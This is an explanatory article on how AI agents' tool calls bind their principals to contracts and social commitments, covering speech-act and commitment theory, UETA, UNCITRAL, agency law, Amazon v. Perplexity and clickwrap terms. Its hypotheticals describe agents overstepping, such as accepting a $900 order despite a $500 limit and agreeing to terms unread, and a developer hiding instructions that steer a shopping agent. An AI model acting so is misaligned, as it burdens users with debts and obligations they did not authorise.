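# AI agent actions that create binding legal or social commitments

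## What it means for an AI agent to make a commitment

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools on someone's behalf. Companies and private users use AI agents to answer mail, order goods, fill in forms and deal with customers. Some of these actions commit the user to an outsider. A commitment is one party's obligation to another to do something, often under a condition or by a date.

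An AI agent in a small company's purchasing office might delete an old spreadsheet, then reply "Yes, we accept" to a supplier's email offering 40 desks at €300 each, with delivery by 14 March and payment within 30 days of delivery. The deletion changes little beyond the company's disk. A colleague may have to restore the file from a backup, but nobody outside the company gains a claim on anyone. The reply changes even less on the computer, because the mail program only stores one more short message. But the supplier now owes the company 40 desks, the company owes €12,000 if they arrive, and each can hold the other to the agreement.

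*Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003) describes this difference as one between "natural" and "institutional" attributes. The colour of a product on sale is a natural attribute, which talk alone does not change, while its price is an institutional one, which exists because the parties agree that certain acts set it. In these terms, a file's presence on a disk is natural and the €12,000 debt is institutional.

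### Acting through tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as delete_file(path) or send_message(recipient, text). Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model determines when to request one, and ordinary code runs it and returns the result to the conversation. The model can then make another call or stop. Both of the AI agent's acts in the purchasing office are tool calls.

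The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI agent acts. The supplier is the counterparty, the outside party the AI agent deals with. In law, "agent" has long meant a person with legal power to bind another person by acting for them, and an AI agent is not a legal agent merely because it shares the name.

### Promises as acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in the 1950s that people use speech to do things as well as to describe things. Someone who says "I resign" or "I promise" in the right circumstances has thereby resigned or promised. Philosophers call these speech acts. Austin used the term "commissives" for speech acts whose point is to commit the speaker to a course of action, such as promising, guaranteeing and contracting. Searle kept that definition in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* but rebuilt most of Austin's other categories.

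A description is meant to match the world, while a commissive, such as a promise, commits the speaker to making the world match the words. Searle illustrates the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the error by correcting his list. If the shopper's list said "bacon" and he comes home with pork chops, changing the list doesn't fix his mistake. Similarly, an AI agent can correct a wrong entry in a company's inventory database, because the entry is a description. But if the agent has emailed a promise to pay, editing the sent message does not cancel the debt.

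Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, set out the conditions for a sound promise. In plain words:

- Speaker and hearer understand each other, and nobody is joking, acting or under threat.
- The words describe a future act of the speaker's own.
- The hearer would rather have the act done than not, and the speaker believes so. (Otherwise it is closer to a threat.)
- It is not obvious that the speaker would do it anyway.
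- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker intends the words to create an obligation.
- The speaker means the hearer to recognise these intentions from the words, and the words are ones that the language conventionally uses for promising.

Searle argues that words can create an obligation in the same way that a touchdown can create six points. Just as the rules of football make crossing the goal line count as scoring, the rules of language make certain utterances count as taking on an obligation.

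The conditions about intention are hard to apply to software. Searle holds that a speaker who can show he never meant to take on an obligation has shown that he made no promise. Philosophers dispute whether a language model intends anything in this sense, and a supplier reading an email from one has no way to check. Searle does accept that a person who promises with no intention of performing has still promised, because by using the words he takes responsibility for having that intention. But his analysis still requires the intention to take on an obligation.

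In *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002), a paper on how software agents negotiate, Fornara and Colombetti define a commitment as a public fact that every participant can observe and check, independent of anyone's mental states. They point out that definitions based on beliefs and intentions may suit programs built to cooperate, but fail when competing vendors' programs meet, since no party can make strong assumptions about how another's program reasons. The public definition is more useful for AI agents because it leaves open whether machines have intentions and is closer to the law, which looks mainly at outward conduct.

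### The parts of a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as C(x, y, G, p): a debtor x owes a creditor y that the condition p will come about, within a social group G whose norms apply. "Debtor" and "creditor" here have nothing special to do with money. Singh left time out for simplicity. Fornara and Colombetti put it in, along with explicit conditions, and Fornara and Colombetti (2004), in *A commitment-based approach to agent communication*, again attach times to what the debtor owes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, draw on this line of work for a version with six slots:

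c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a set time window, unless a release frees the debtor. The exchange about the desks contains two commitments, because each side owes the other something.

| Slot | What the company owes | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | the company | the supplier |
| Creditor (y) | the supplier | the company |
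| Condition (φ) | 40 desks arrive by 14 March | the company agrees to pay on those terms |
| Action (α) | pay €12,000 | deliver 40 desks |
| Time window (δ) | 30 days from delivery | until 14 March |
| Release (ρ) | the supplier waives payment | the company waives delivery |

The price, the dates and the condition all come from the supplier's email, not from the words "Yes, we accept". Searle analysed only full, explicit promises and set aside elliptical ones like this, but the short form is common in business correspondence.

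The company is the debtor because it owes the money, even though the AI agent produced the words. Tang and colleagues study a different case, in which an assistant tells its own user "I will remind you tomorrow" and is itself the debtor. Whether it can keep such a promise is a separate problem. They exclude text that an AI agent writes on the user's behalf, such as a drafted email, because it doesn't commit the agent itself. But once the agent sends that email to a supplier, the email may well commit the user.

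These theories seem to rule out what the AI agent has just done. Searle holds that a person cannot promise that someone else will do something, only that he will see to it that they do. Fornara and Colombetti likewise hold that one participant cannot directly commit another. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same rule the foundation of Promise Theory, a formal account of cooperation between independent parties. Read strictly, the rule means that the AI agent cannot bind the company. The difficulty disappears if the company counts as the speaker and the AI agent as its means of speaking. Whether the company does count as the speaker depends on the law of attribution, under which a program's actions can be treated as those of a particular person.

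### From offer to payment

Fornara and Colombetti's model tracks how a commitment changes state over time. They analyse a business proposal as a request joined to a promise. The supplier asks the company to take on a conditional debt, and promises the desks if it does. A request cannot bind the person who receives it, so the company's debt is at first only a "precommitment", which the company can accept or reject. If nobody answers before a time limit, the precommitment lapses. In this model, if an AI agent leaves the supplier's email unanswered, its principal owes nothing and does not get the desks.

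"Yes, we accept" changes both commitments. The company's becomes conditional, so it will owe €12,000 if the desks are delivered. The supplier's depended on this acceptance, so it becomes due, and the supplier must now deliver by 14 March.

Suppose the desks arrive on 10 March. The supplier has met its commitment, and the company now has 30 days to pay. It meets its own commitment if it pays in that time and breaks it otherwise. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, describes the same stages for a buyer and adds two less obvious outcomes. A buyer who pays before the goods arrive has already satisfied the commitment. If the goods never arrive and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires and the buyer has not breached it.

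The supplier could also write "forget the invoice". That is a release, in which the creditor frees the debtor from a commitment that has been neither met nor broken. The models differ on whether the debtor can cancel a commitment itself. Singh's model allows this, subject to the group's policies, but in Fornara and Colombetti's 2002 model only the creditor can cancel a commitment once it is made.

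In Fornara and Colombetti's model, a debtor who commits to an event within a set period, such as a payment, breaks the commitment only if the period ends without it. A debtor who commits to keeping something true throughout the period, such as holding a price for a week, breaks the commitment at the first lapse. The outcome is final in both cases, so a late payment does not turn a broken commitment into a kept one. The model does not cover penalties for lateness.

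Researchers also differ on when a commitment begins. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi required that the creditor want the promised thing and that both sides know this. Singh finds that too strong. He argues that a professor who posts a letter offering a student an assistantship is committed from the moment of posting, before the student reads it. If the letter gets lost, the professor escapes the commitment only because nobody knows about it. On Singh's account, when an AI agent sends an offer, the commitment holds immediately, even if no person on either side reads the offer for hours.

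### Legal and social commitments

Courts and public authorities enforce legal commitments, while social commitments rest on trust, reputation and complaint. The difference can be stated in terms of Singh's group G, which supplies the norms and acts as the "court of appeals" when debtor and creditor disagree. For a legal claim, G is a whole society or a legally relevant part of it, such as a city. For a social commitment, G may be an office, a trade, or the people at a bus stop, who owe it to each other not to cut in line even though none of them has said so.

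An AI agent can create a purely social commitment in a single chat message. In an example from *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that serves a whole team tells Alice it will book a meeting room once the agenda is final. If it doesn't book the room, Alice is unlikely to sue, but she can complain or stop relying on the assistant. Burgess writes more generally that a client whose expectations aren't met starts to watch the provider more closely or finds another one.

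Terms of service can create a legal commitment without a social one. Burgess notes that people often agree to such terms with little thought and then forget them, and that the agreement still shifts responsibility for safe use onto the user. If an AI agent clicks "I agree" while setting up an account for a user, probably no employee of the provider has heard of that user or will feel let down if the user forgets a clause. The provider can still enforce the terms if they are valid.

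The AI agent's order for desks is both a legal and a social commitment. If the company doesn't pay, the supplier can sue, and it can also demand cash in advance next time and warn other suppliers. The social commitment can remain even if the legal one fails. A court might find that the agent's reply never bound the company, but a supplier who turned away another buyer because of that reply will still think the company broke its word.

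AI agents have already made deals that people then carried out. In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company had its Claude models trade employees' personal belongings for a week. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part with $100 each, and that the agents posted listings, made offers and haggled on Slack. The agents struck 186 deals, and the employees then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Colleagues in the same office have good social reasons to honour such deals, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strangers or a court would treat them.

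### Four kinds of act

An AI agent can create or alter a principal's commitments through four kinds of act. One is acceptance, in which the agent agrees, often by pressing a button, to terms the other side has already written in full. With promises and offers, the agent writes the terms itself in a message to a customer or supplier, and can include a price or date that nobody at the company chose.

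Filings go to an authority, such as a tax office or a court. They resemble what Searle calls declarations, acts like resigning or appointing someone, which change a person's status just by being performed successfully. Unlike a promise, which needs only the rules of language, most declarations need an institution whose rules give the words their effect. For example, an application counts as filed because of the authority's rules. Filings usually also contain statements of fact, which commit the filer to their truth.

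A commitment with a deadline, such as a payment date, a renewal date or a date for reply, can be broken when the deadline passes, even if no one sends a message. For example, an AI agent that handles a company's invoices can break the company's commitment to a desk supplier by making no tool call before the payment date.

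## How a program's act binds the person behind it

If the company refuses to pay for the 40 desks its AI agent accepted, the supplier has to show a court that the acceptance matched an offer, that the acceptance was the company's own act, and that the terms included the price and dates the supplier wants to enforce. The supplier does not have to show that the language model intended anything or that anyone at the company read the messages.

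### Offer, acceptance and outward conduct

An offer is a proposal definite enough for the other side to turn it into a contract by agreeing. The supplier's email is an offer because it specifies the goods, price, delivery date and payment period. An ordinary price list usually is not, and courts generally treat it as an invitation to customers to make offers. If the AI agent answers a price list with "We'll take 40", its message is the offer, and no contract exists until the supplier agrees.

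Acceptance means agreeing to the offer as it stands. If the AI agent had written "Yes, if you deliver by 7 March", a common-law court would usually treat the reply as a counter-offer, which rejects the supplier's offer and replaces it with a new one. Common-law courts also look for consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. Here the supplier gives desks and the buyer gives money.

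To decide whether someone has agreed to a contract, courts ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from the words, conduct and circumstances. Lawyers call this the objective test of assent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a well-known Virginia case from 1954, Zehmer wrote over drinks on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell Lucy their farm for $50,000, and the couple both signed. Zehmer later said he had been joking. The court made the couple sell anyway, because Lucy had good reason to take the paper seriously and nobody had told him it was a joke.

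Zehmer's joke was not a promise by Searle's conditions, but contract law protects the listener. A supplier who receives a clear acceptance therefore doesn't need to know whether a person, a template or a language model wrote it. However, a counterparty who knows that the words do not reflect real agreement cannot rely on them.

Zehmer signed the bill himself. If a stranger had forged his signature, the bill would have looked just as convincing, but Zehmer would have owed Lucy nothing. So a court must also decide whose act it was. This step is called attribution, and most of the relevant law for software dates from around 2000.

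### Contracts that no person has read

In 1999 the US commissioners who draft model statutes for the states approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act gives electronic contracts and signatures the same standing as paper ones. It covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

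The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without anyone reviewing each step. An AI agent that answers suppliers' emails fits these words. Section 14, which appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* as that state enacted it, contains three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract between their users, even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or of the resulting terms.
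- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, for example when the individual freely does something that he or she has reason to know will make the program complete the deal.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The drafters' commentary illustrates the two-program case with a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stock runs low, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and ships the parts. Nobody at either firm looks at the exchange. The drafters answered the objection that nobody intended this particular contract by saying that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. The carmaker's staff decided to buy parts this way when they set up the system.

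Under section 15, a message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, even if no individual is aware of it. If an offer reaches the purchasing office on a Saturday night and the AI agent accepts it within a minute, the contract could exist before any employee opens the mailbox on Monday.

Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure such as a password works. According to the commentary, a person acts by typing a name on an emailed order, by having an authorised employee type it, or by running a computer programmed to issue the order. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine itself.

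In the desk case, the supplier would point out that the reply came from the company's own mail account, which the company had put an AI agent in charge of. The company could answer with evidence that a hacker sent the message. Even if the court attributes the reply to the company, its effect under section 9 still depends on the context and other law. Section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed through electronic agents. This defeats the argument that there is no contract because no human took part, but a vague or conditional reply from an AI agent is no more an acceptance than the same reply from a clerk.

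The Act was written on the assumption that software stays within preset limits. The carmaker's computer fits that assumption because it orders only when stock falls to a level that a person chose. But nobody at the desk buyer wrote a rule that produces the sentence "Yes, we accept". The Act's commentary mentions programs that might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

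The statute is better read as covering AI agents. Its definition depends on the absence of human review, whatever kind of program is involved, and in the commentary, intention flows from the use of the machine as well as its programming. A company that wants to escape a deal could argue that it had no such intention because another firm trained the model. Accepting that argument would give companies a way out of their contracts whenever they chose less predictable software.

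### The federal rule and New York

The E-SIGN Act of 2000, found in the U.S. Code under *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, has a rule on electronic agents for transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Under this rule, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person to be bound.

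The U.S. Code defines "electronic agent" in nearly the same words as UETA but does not define "legally attributable." The federal rule therefore removes one objection to a contract but leaves the main dispute, whether the program's act is attributable to the person, to other law. A state that adopts UETA in its approved form may apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rule of validity, and most states have done so.

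New York has its own statute on electronic signatures and never adopted UETA's section 14. A New York buyer whose AI agent orders desks from New Jersey still cannot avoid the contract solely because no human reviewed the order, since E-SIGN applies to interstate sales. But no New York statute provides that two programs can make a contract that nobody reads, and the seller would have to rely on the state's case law to show that the agent's order is attributable to the buyer. The result may well be the same as under UETA, but with more room for dispute.

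### The UN model law and unexpected outputs

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Unlike the American statutes, it mentions systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, which is how language models usually run.

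UNCITRAL (2025) published the law with a guide that explains each article. Article 5 contains the now familiar rule that a contract does not fail merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 goes further than UETA on attribution:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, such as the rules of a trading platform that both have joined, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
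3. An unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny attribution.

According to the guide, applying the second rule means finding the person with the strongest link to the action. Judges may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and how the parties usually deal with each other. The user doesn't have to know about each step the system takes. The rule helps when one company runs an AI agent and another company's customers use it. If a dentist orders gloves through a shopping agent that a technology firm hosts, the dentist is normally the buyer, even though the firm's servers produced the order.

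Attribution under article 7 only links the output to a person; other law determines whether that person owes money or damages. The drafters considered a rule for deciding what a user "intended" or "knew" when a system acts without review. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. They left the rule out because national laws differ too much, so judges will have to develop one.

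UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception. The counterparty cannot rely on the system's action if two conditions both hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the counterparty knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

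The guide says that "unexpected" means a surprise so serious that the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known. Article 8 covers programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but still produce odd results. It does not cover typing errors by a person, which fall under other rules.

The second condition matters most. If an AI agent agrees to pay €30,000 per desk because of a formatting error, the supplier can hardly claim to have thought the company expected that price. If the agent agrees to €330 instead of €300, the supplier sees an ordinary price and can rely on it, even if the company is surprised. Article 8 resembles the limit on the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, and a country that omits the article may reach similar results through its law of mistake.

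### English and continental law

English courts also judge agreement from outward conduct. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a dispute about a sale of oats, Judge Blackburn explained that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is agreeing to the other side's terms, he is bound as if he had meant to agree.

English courts dealt with machines that make contracts long before AI agents existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready for customers, and that a customer accepts by using it. The owner need not be present or know that the customer exists. The ticket referred to conditions excluding liability for injuries, but the contract already existed when the machine issued it, so those conditions came too late to become part of the contract.

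The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate contracts formed or performed by computer code. England has no direct counterpart to UETA's section 14, so an English judge would reach the same result by applying ordinary case law.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case that English lawyers follow closely, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. The Court of Appeal held that the trades were contracts. To decide what the trader knew, the majority looked at the state of mind of the person who had written the trading program, because the program always did the same thing with the same inputs. This method fits language models poorly because the people who train them, unlike the programmer of a fixed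 trading rule, cannot say in advance what replies a model will send to suppliers.

Continental lawyers usually start from the will of the parties. German law builds contracts from declarations of intent (*Willenserklärungen*), and a program has no will to declare. German lawyers therefore usually treat the program's output as the declaration of the person who operates the system. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a customer's entry on an airline's automated booking site means what a human recipient could understand from it in good faith, regardless of how the booking software would process it.

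Machine learning has revived the older worry about whether a program's output expresses its user's will. UNCITRAL's drafters recorded doubts about whether the output of a non-deterministic system can do so, but they assumed that existing law could handle the problem. The European Commission was less sure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that the Commission was weighing whether to bring the UN model law into EU law or to rely on softer tools such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

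The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model rules, adopted principles on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted by the institute's reporters, contains terms that businesses could put into their agreements, though the institute had not approved the May 2026 draft. Such terms could supply the agreed procedure that applies first under article 7 of the UN model law.

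### Instrument or legal agent

Under these statutes, the user, not the program, makes the contract. Scholars disagree about why, and the reason matters when an AI agent does something its user had forbidden.

Deborah DeMott argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is a tool, "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" (quoted in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik's 2026 review of the article). DeMott was the sole reporter, or principal drafter, of the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The legal agent owes loyalty to the principal, submits to the principal's control and can be liable for losses, which requires having some assets. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no assets. On DeMott's view, its ability to work without supervision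 does not change its status as a tool.

Other scholars find agency law useful even if the fit is imperfect. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on both agency law and the economic theory of principal–agent problems, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another and knows more than that party. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also proposes adapting agency law to AI over time. Two doctrines of agency law matter most for contracts.

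Apparent authority binds a principal who led the counterparty to believe that someone could act on its behalf. Suppose a company calls an employee its purchasing manager and pays for everything she orders for three years. It cannot then refuse an order because she exceeded a spending limit it had kept private. The belief must come from the company's own conduct, so the employee's assurance that she has authority isn't enough.

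A principal who learns what an unauthorised agent has done and approves it, in words or by keeping the benefits, ratifies the act and is bound as though the agent had authority from the start.

DeMott accepts that apparent authority could give courts a basis for liability when a business holds out a tool in its dealings with others. Mik doubts that courts need it, because if an AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for it. Mik also points out that the doctrine assumes the counterparty sees both an agent and a principal, whereas a shopper who deals with an Amazon bot probably sees only Amazon. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of Air Canada's chatbot, treating it as part of the airline's website. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the AI agent works in the background or deals only with another AI agent.

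Mik's objection is stronger for chatbots on a company's own website than for AI agents that write to outsiders. A supplier who gets a message signed "Ada, purchasing assistant for Hartley Dental" has some reason to think of Ada and the dental practice separately, and to wonder what Ada is allowed to buy.

If AI agents were treated as legal agents, other rules of agency law would apply too, including the rule that a principal is generally treated as knowing what the agent knows about the business at hand. A company could then be held to "know" every document its AI agent has processed, including a warning on page 60 of a supplier's manual. DeMott suggests that applying the rule this way might simplify litigation. Mik urges caution because the doctrine concerns what humans know, and information stored in a neural network's weights is hard to extract.

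Agency law also assumes that the agent answers to its principal. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers, who keep a persistent and mostly hidden influence over how an AI agent behaves while it acts for someone else. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that gives a shopping agent instructions, hidden from the user, to favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. A seller can usually hold the user to the order despite this influence, but it matters a good deal when the user tries to recover the loss from the developer.

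In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI programs agents but argue that the people who design, deploy and use them are responsible. Since the programs have no intentions, a rule that depends on intention might let their users escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards, either by ascribing to the program the intention that its conduct would normally show or by asking whether it behaved as a reasonable person would. They also argue that using a program in place of a human agent should not lower the duty of care a person owes. Their essay is mainly about harms such as defamation and copyright infringement. Contract law needs less reform on this point because its test of assent is already objective.

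### A $900 order with a $500 limit

Suppose a dental practice tells its AI agent to buy a printer for at most $500. A seller emails an offer of a printer at its normal price of $900, and the agent replies "We accept." The seller doesn't know about the limit.

If the AI agent is an instrument, the practice has accepted the offer. The $500 limit is a private instruction to the practice's own tool and has no effect on the seller. A reasonable seller would take the reply as agreement, so the practice owes $900. UETA supports the same result, as does the UN model law, even in a country that has enacted article 8. The practice might persuade a judge that it could not have expected the agent to ignore a clear limit, but the seller had no reason to suspect a problem.

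Under agency law, the AI agent had actual authority only up to $500, so the court has to ask what the practice led the seller to believe. If the practice had paid for earlier orders from the same agent at similar prices, the agent had apparent authority and the contract binds the practice. If the practice had never dealt with this seller, and the only sign of authority was the AI agent's own message, the practice may owe nothing. The seller could then sue a human agent for claiming authority they did not have, but an AI agent cannot be sued.

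Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court treats the AI agent as intending what its words express, which is to buy at $900. The practice gains no legal advantage from using software instead of an employee. A dentist who wants the money back would seek it from the developer, perhaps by arguing that a reasonably designed purchasing agent would respect a spending limit.

Changing the facts shows where the instrument view and the agency view part:

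| Facts | AI agent as instrument | Agency law by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The practice has paid this seller for similar orders from the agent | Contract at $900 | Contract at $900, through apparent authority |
| The agent told the seller about the $500 limit earlier in the exchange | Probably no contract, since the seller had reason to doubt the acceptance | Probably no contract, since the seller had reason to doubt the agent's authority |
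| The seller has had no contact with the practice except through the agent | Contract at $900 | Probably no contract |
| The same, but the practice learns the price and keeps the printer | Contract at $900 | Contract at $900, through ratification |

The views differ only when the seller is a stranger and the practice has done nothing to vouch for the agent. Even then, a court might find that giving the agent a company email address and letting it write to sellers amounted to vouching for it. The instrument view is simpler for sellers, who cannot inspect an AI agent's instructions. It also puts the loss on the party that could have prevented it.

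The practice could have prevented it with ordinary software. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that common designs such as client–server architecture, in which one program must request actions from another, address several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a payment server can reject any charge above $500, whatever the language model writes. But if the AI agent has already accepted by email, the practice may still owe $900 even though its server blocks the payment.

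### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a US federal appeals court had to decide whether a user or a developer was acting when an AI agent visited a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating it. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

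Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions belonged to Perplexity, whose servers directed them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address and card number at checkout, and argued that any intent belonged to the user. A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned from the wording of the federal statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant is a tool. To "access" a computer is to enter it, and only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did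 not amount to entry, so on these facts the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary Comet users into accomplices to a crime.

The ruling fits DeMott's view, since it treats the AI agent as the user's tool. But it does not settle who is bound by a contract, because the judges considered who had accessed a computer, not who had agreed to what terms. Under this ruling, a dentist who sends the Assistant to Amazon for a $500 printer has accessed Amazon. The ruling does not settle whether the dentist has agreed to pay $900 if the Assistant orders a printer at that price. The rule of lenity also does not apply to an ordinary contract dispute, where sparing the buyer leaves the seller with the loss. The court was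 also only assessing whether Amazon was likely to win, on an early record.

Smith stressed the opinion's limits. It sets no general rules for AI agents, leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and allows that a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one who enters. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also reads the opinion as narrow. In the same post, law professor Eric Goldman warns that the ruling invites courts to examine exactly what each developer does, with no clear line for when the developer becomes the legally relevant actor.

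The court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents. It was referring to responsibility in general, so a lower court could still have ruled on a contract. But with so little caselaw, the statutes of 1999 and 2000 and the cases about ticket machines and trading programs remain the main guide to contracts that language models make.

In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service with users. If the user is the one acting on Amazon, the user may also be breaking those terms. Goldman warns that people may run serious legal risks by sending an AI agent to a site without checking whether the site's terms allow one.

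## Accepting terms of service and consent screens

Suppose a dental practice tells its AI agent to open an account with an online booking service and start the free trial. The agent's browser tool loads the sign-up page and returns a screenshot, a text outline of the page's buttons and fields, or both. A cookie banner covers the form, so the agent presses "Accept all". It types in the practice's name, email address and card number. Below these fields is an empty box marked "I agree to the Terms of Service and Privacy Policy", with links to two long documents. The form doesn't require the agent to open either document, so it ticks the box without doing so, presses "Start free trial" and reports that the account is ready.

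The practice probably now has a contract that nobody there has seen. It may have to pay once the trial ends. An arbitration clause would send any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often stops customers from suing as a group. A liability limit often caps what the service must pay at the past year's fees, so if the service lost a month of bookings, it would owe a customer on a free trial close to nothing. Data permissions may let the service analyse or share what the practice enters, including patients' names that the practice has no right to pass on.

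Some terms of service prohibit the use of AI agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred shopping agents and other automated tools that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. An AI agent that accepts a clause like this may put its user in breach by doing so.

In the commitment model, the duty to pay is an ordinary commitment. A data permission is closer to a release because it frees the service from a duty not to use the data. Arbitration clauses and liability limits change what each side can do after the other breaks a commitment.

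In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, Kim describes click-to-agree terms as private laws that move rights from users to companies and liability from companies to users. She expects them to be the most common way of regulating AI in the near future. If the agent picks a bad booking service, the practice may therefore have given up much of its claim against the agent's developer when it signed up for the agent.

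### Notice and assent

Lawyers distinguish clickwrap, in which the customer ticks a box or presses a button to agree, from browsewrap, in which the site's owner treats continued use of the site as agreement. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), an article from the English law firm Cripps, explains that customers can be bound by either without reading the terms. But the seller must have given them a fair chance to see the terms before the contract was formed.

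American courts usually ask whether the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the customer then did something that clearly showed agreement. Ticking a box beside a visible link to the terms normally meets both requirements. The design of the page matters less if the customer already knew the terms.

Courts often refuse to enforce browsewrap terms, which a website posts behind a link without asking users to agree to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer sued after the bookseller cancelled his order, and the company relied on an arbitration clause in its terms of use. Every page of the site linked to those terms, on some pages close to the checkout button. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals still refused to send the case to arbitration, because nothing on the site had told the customer that buying meant agreeing to the terms, and a link near a button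 is not enough by itself.

*Meyer v. Uber* (2017) concerned a screen between the two types. Spencer Meyer registered for Uber on his phone by pressing a button above a line that said he agreed to the linked terms of service by creating an account. Meyer said he had not noticed the line. The Second Circuit held that he had still agreed to arbitrate, because the screen was uncluttered, the line was legible and a reasonably prudent smartphone user would have understood what pressing the button meant.

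The type of transaction can also matter. Proskauer describes *Cody v. Jill Acquisition* (2025), in which a clothes retailer put the link to its terms below the "Place Order" button. Courts had enforced terms on similar-looking pages, but a federal court in California refused to here because the customer had checked out as a guest and so had less reason to expect a continuing relationship with the shop. On this reasoning, an AI agent that buys as a guest may expose its user to fewer terms than one that opens an account.

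The type of device used to accept the terms matters less. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (2026), a federal court in Indiana applied the usual clickwrap rules to a Bitcoin cash machine and sent a scam victim's claim to arbitration.

### When only software saw the page

Unlike Nguyen and Meyer, nobody at the dental practice looked at a screen. Cripps takes the instrument view and concludes that the user is bound anyway. *Meyer* supports this conclusion because the court asked what a reasonable user would have noticed, not what Meyer himself noticed.

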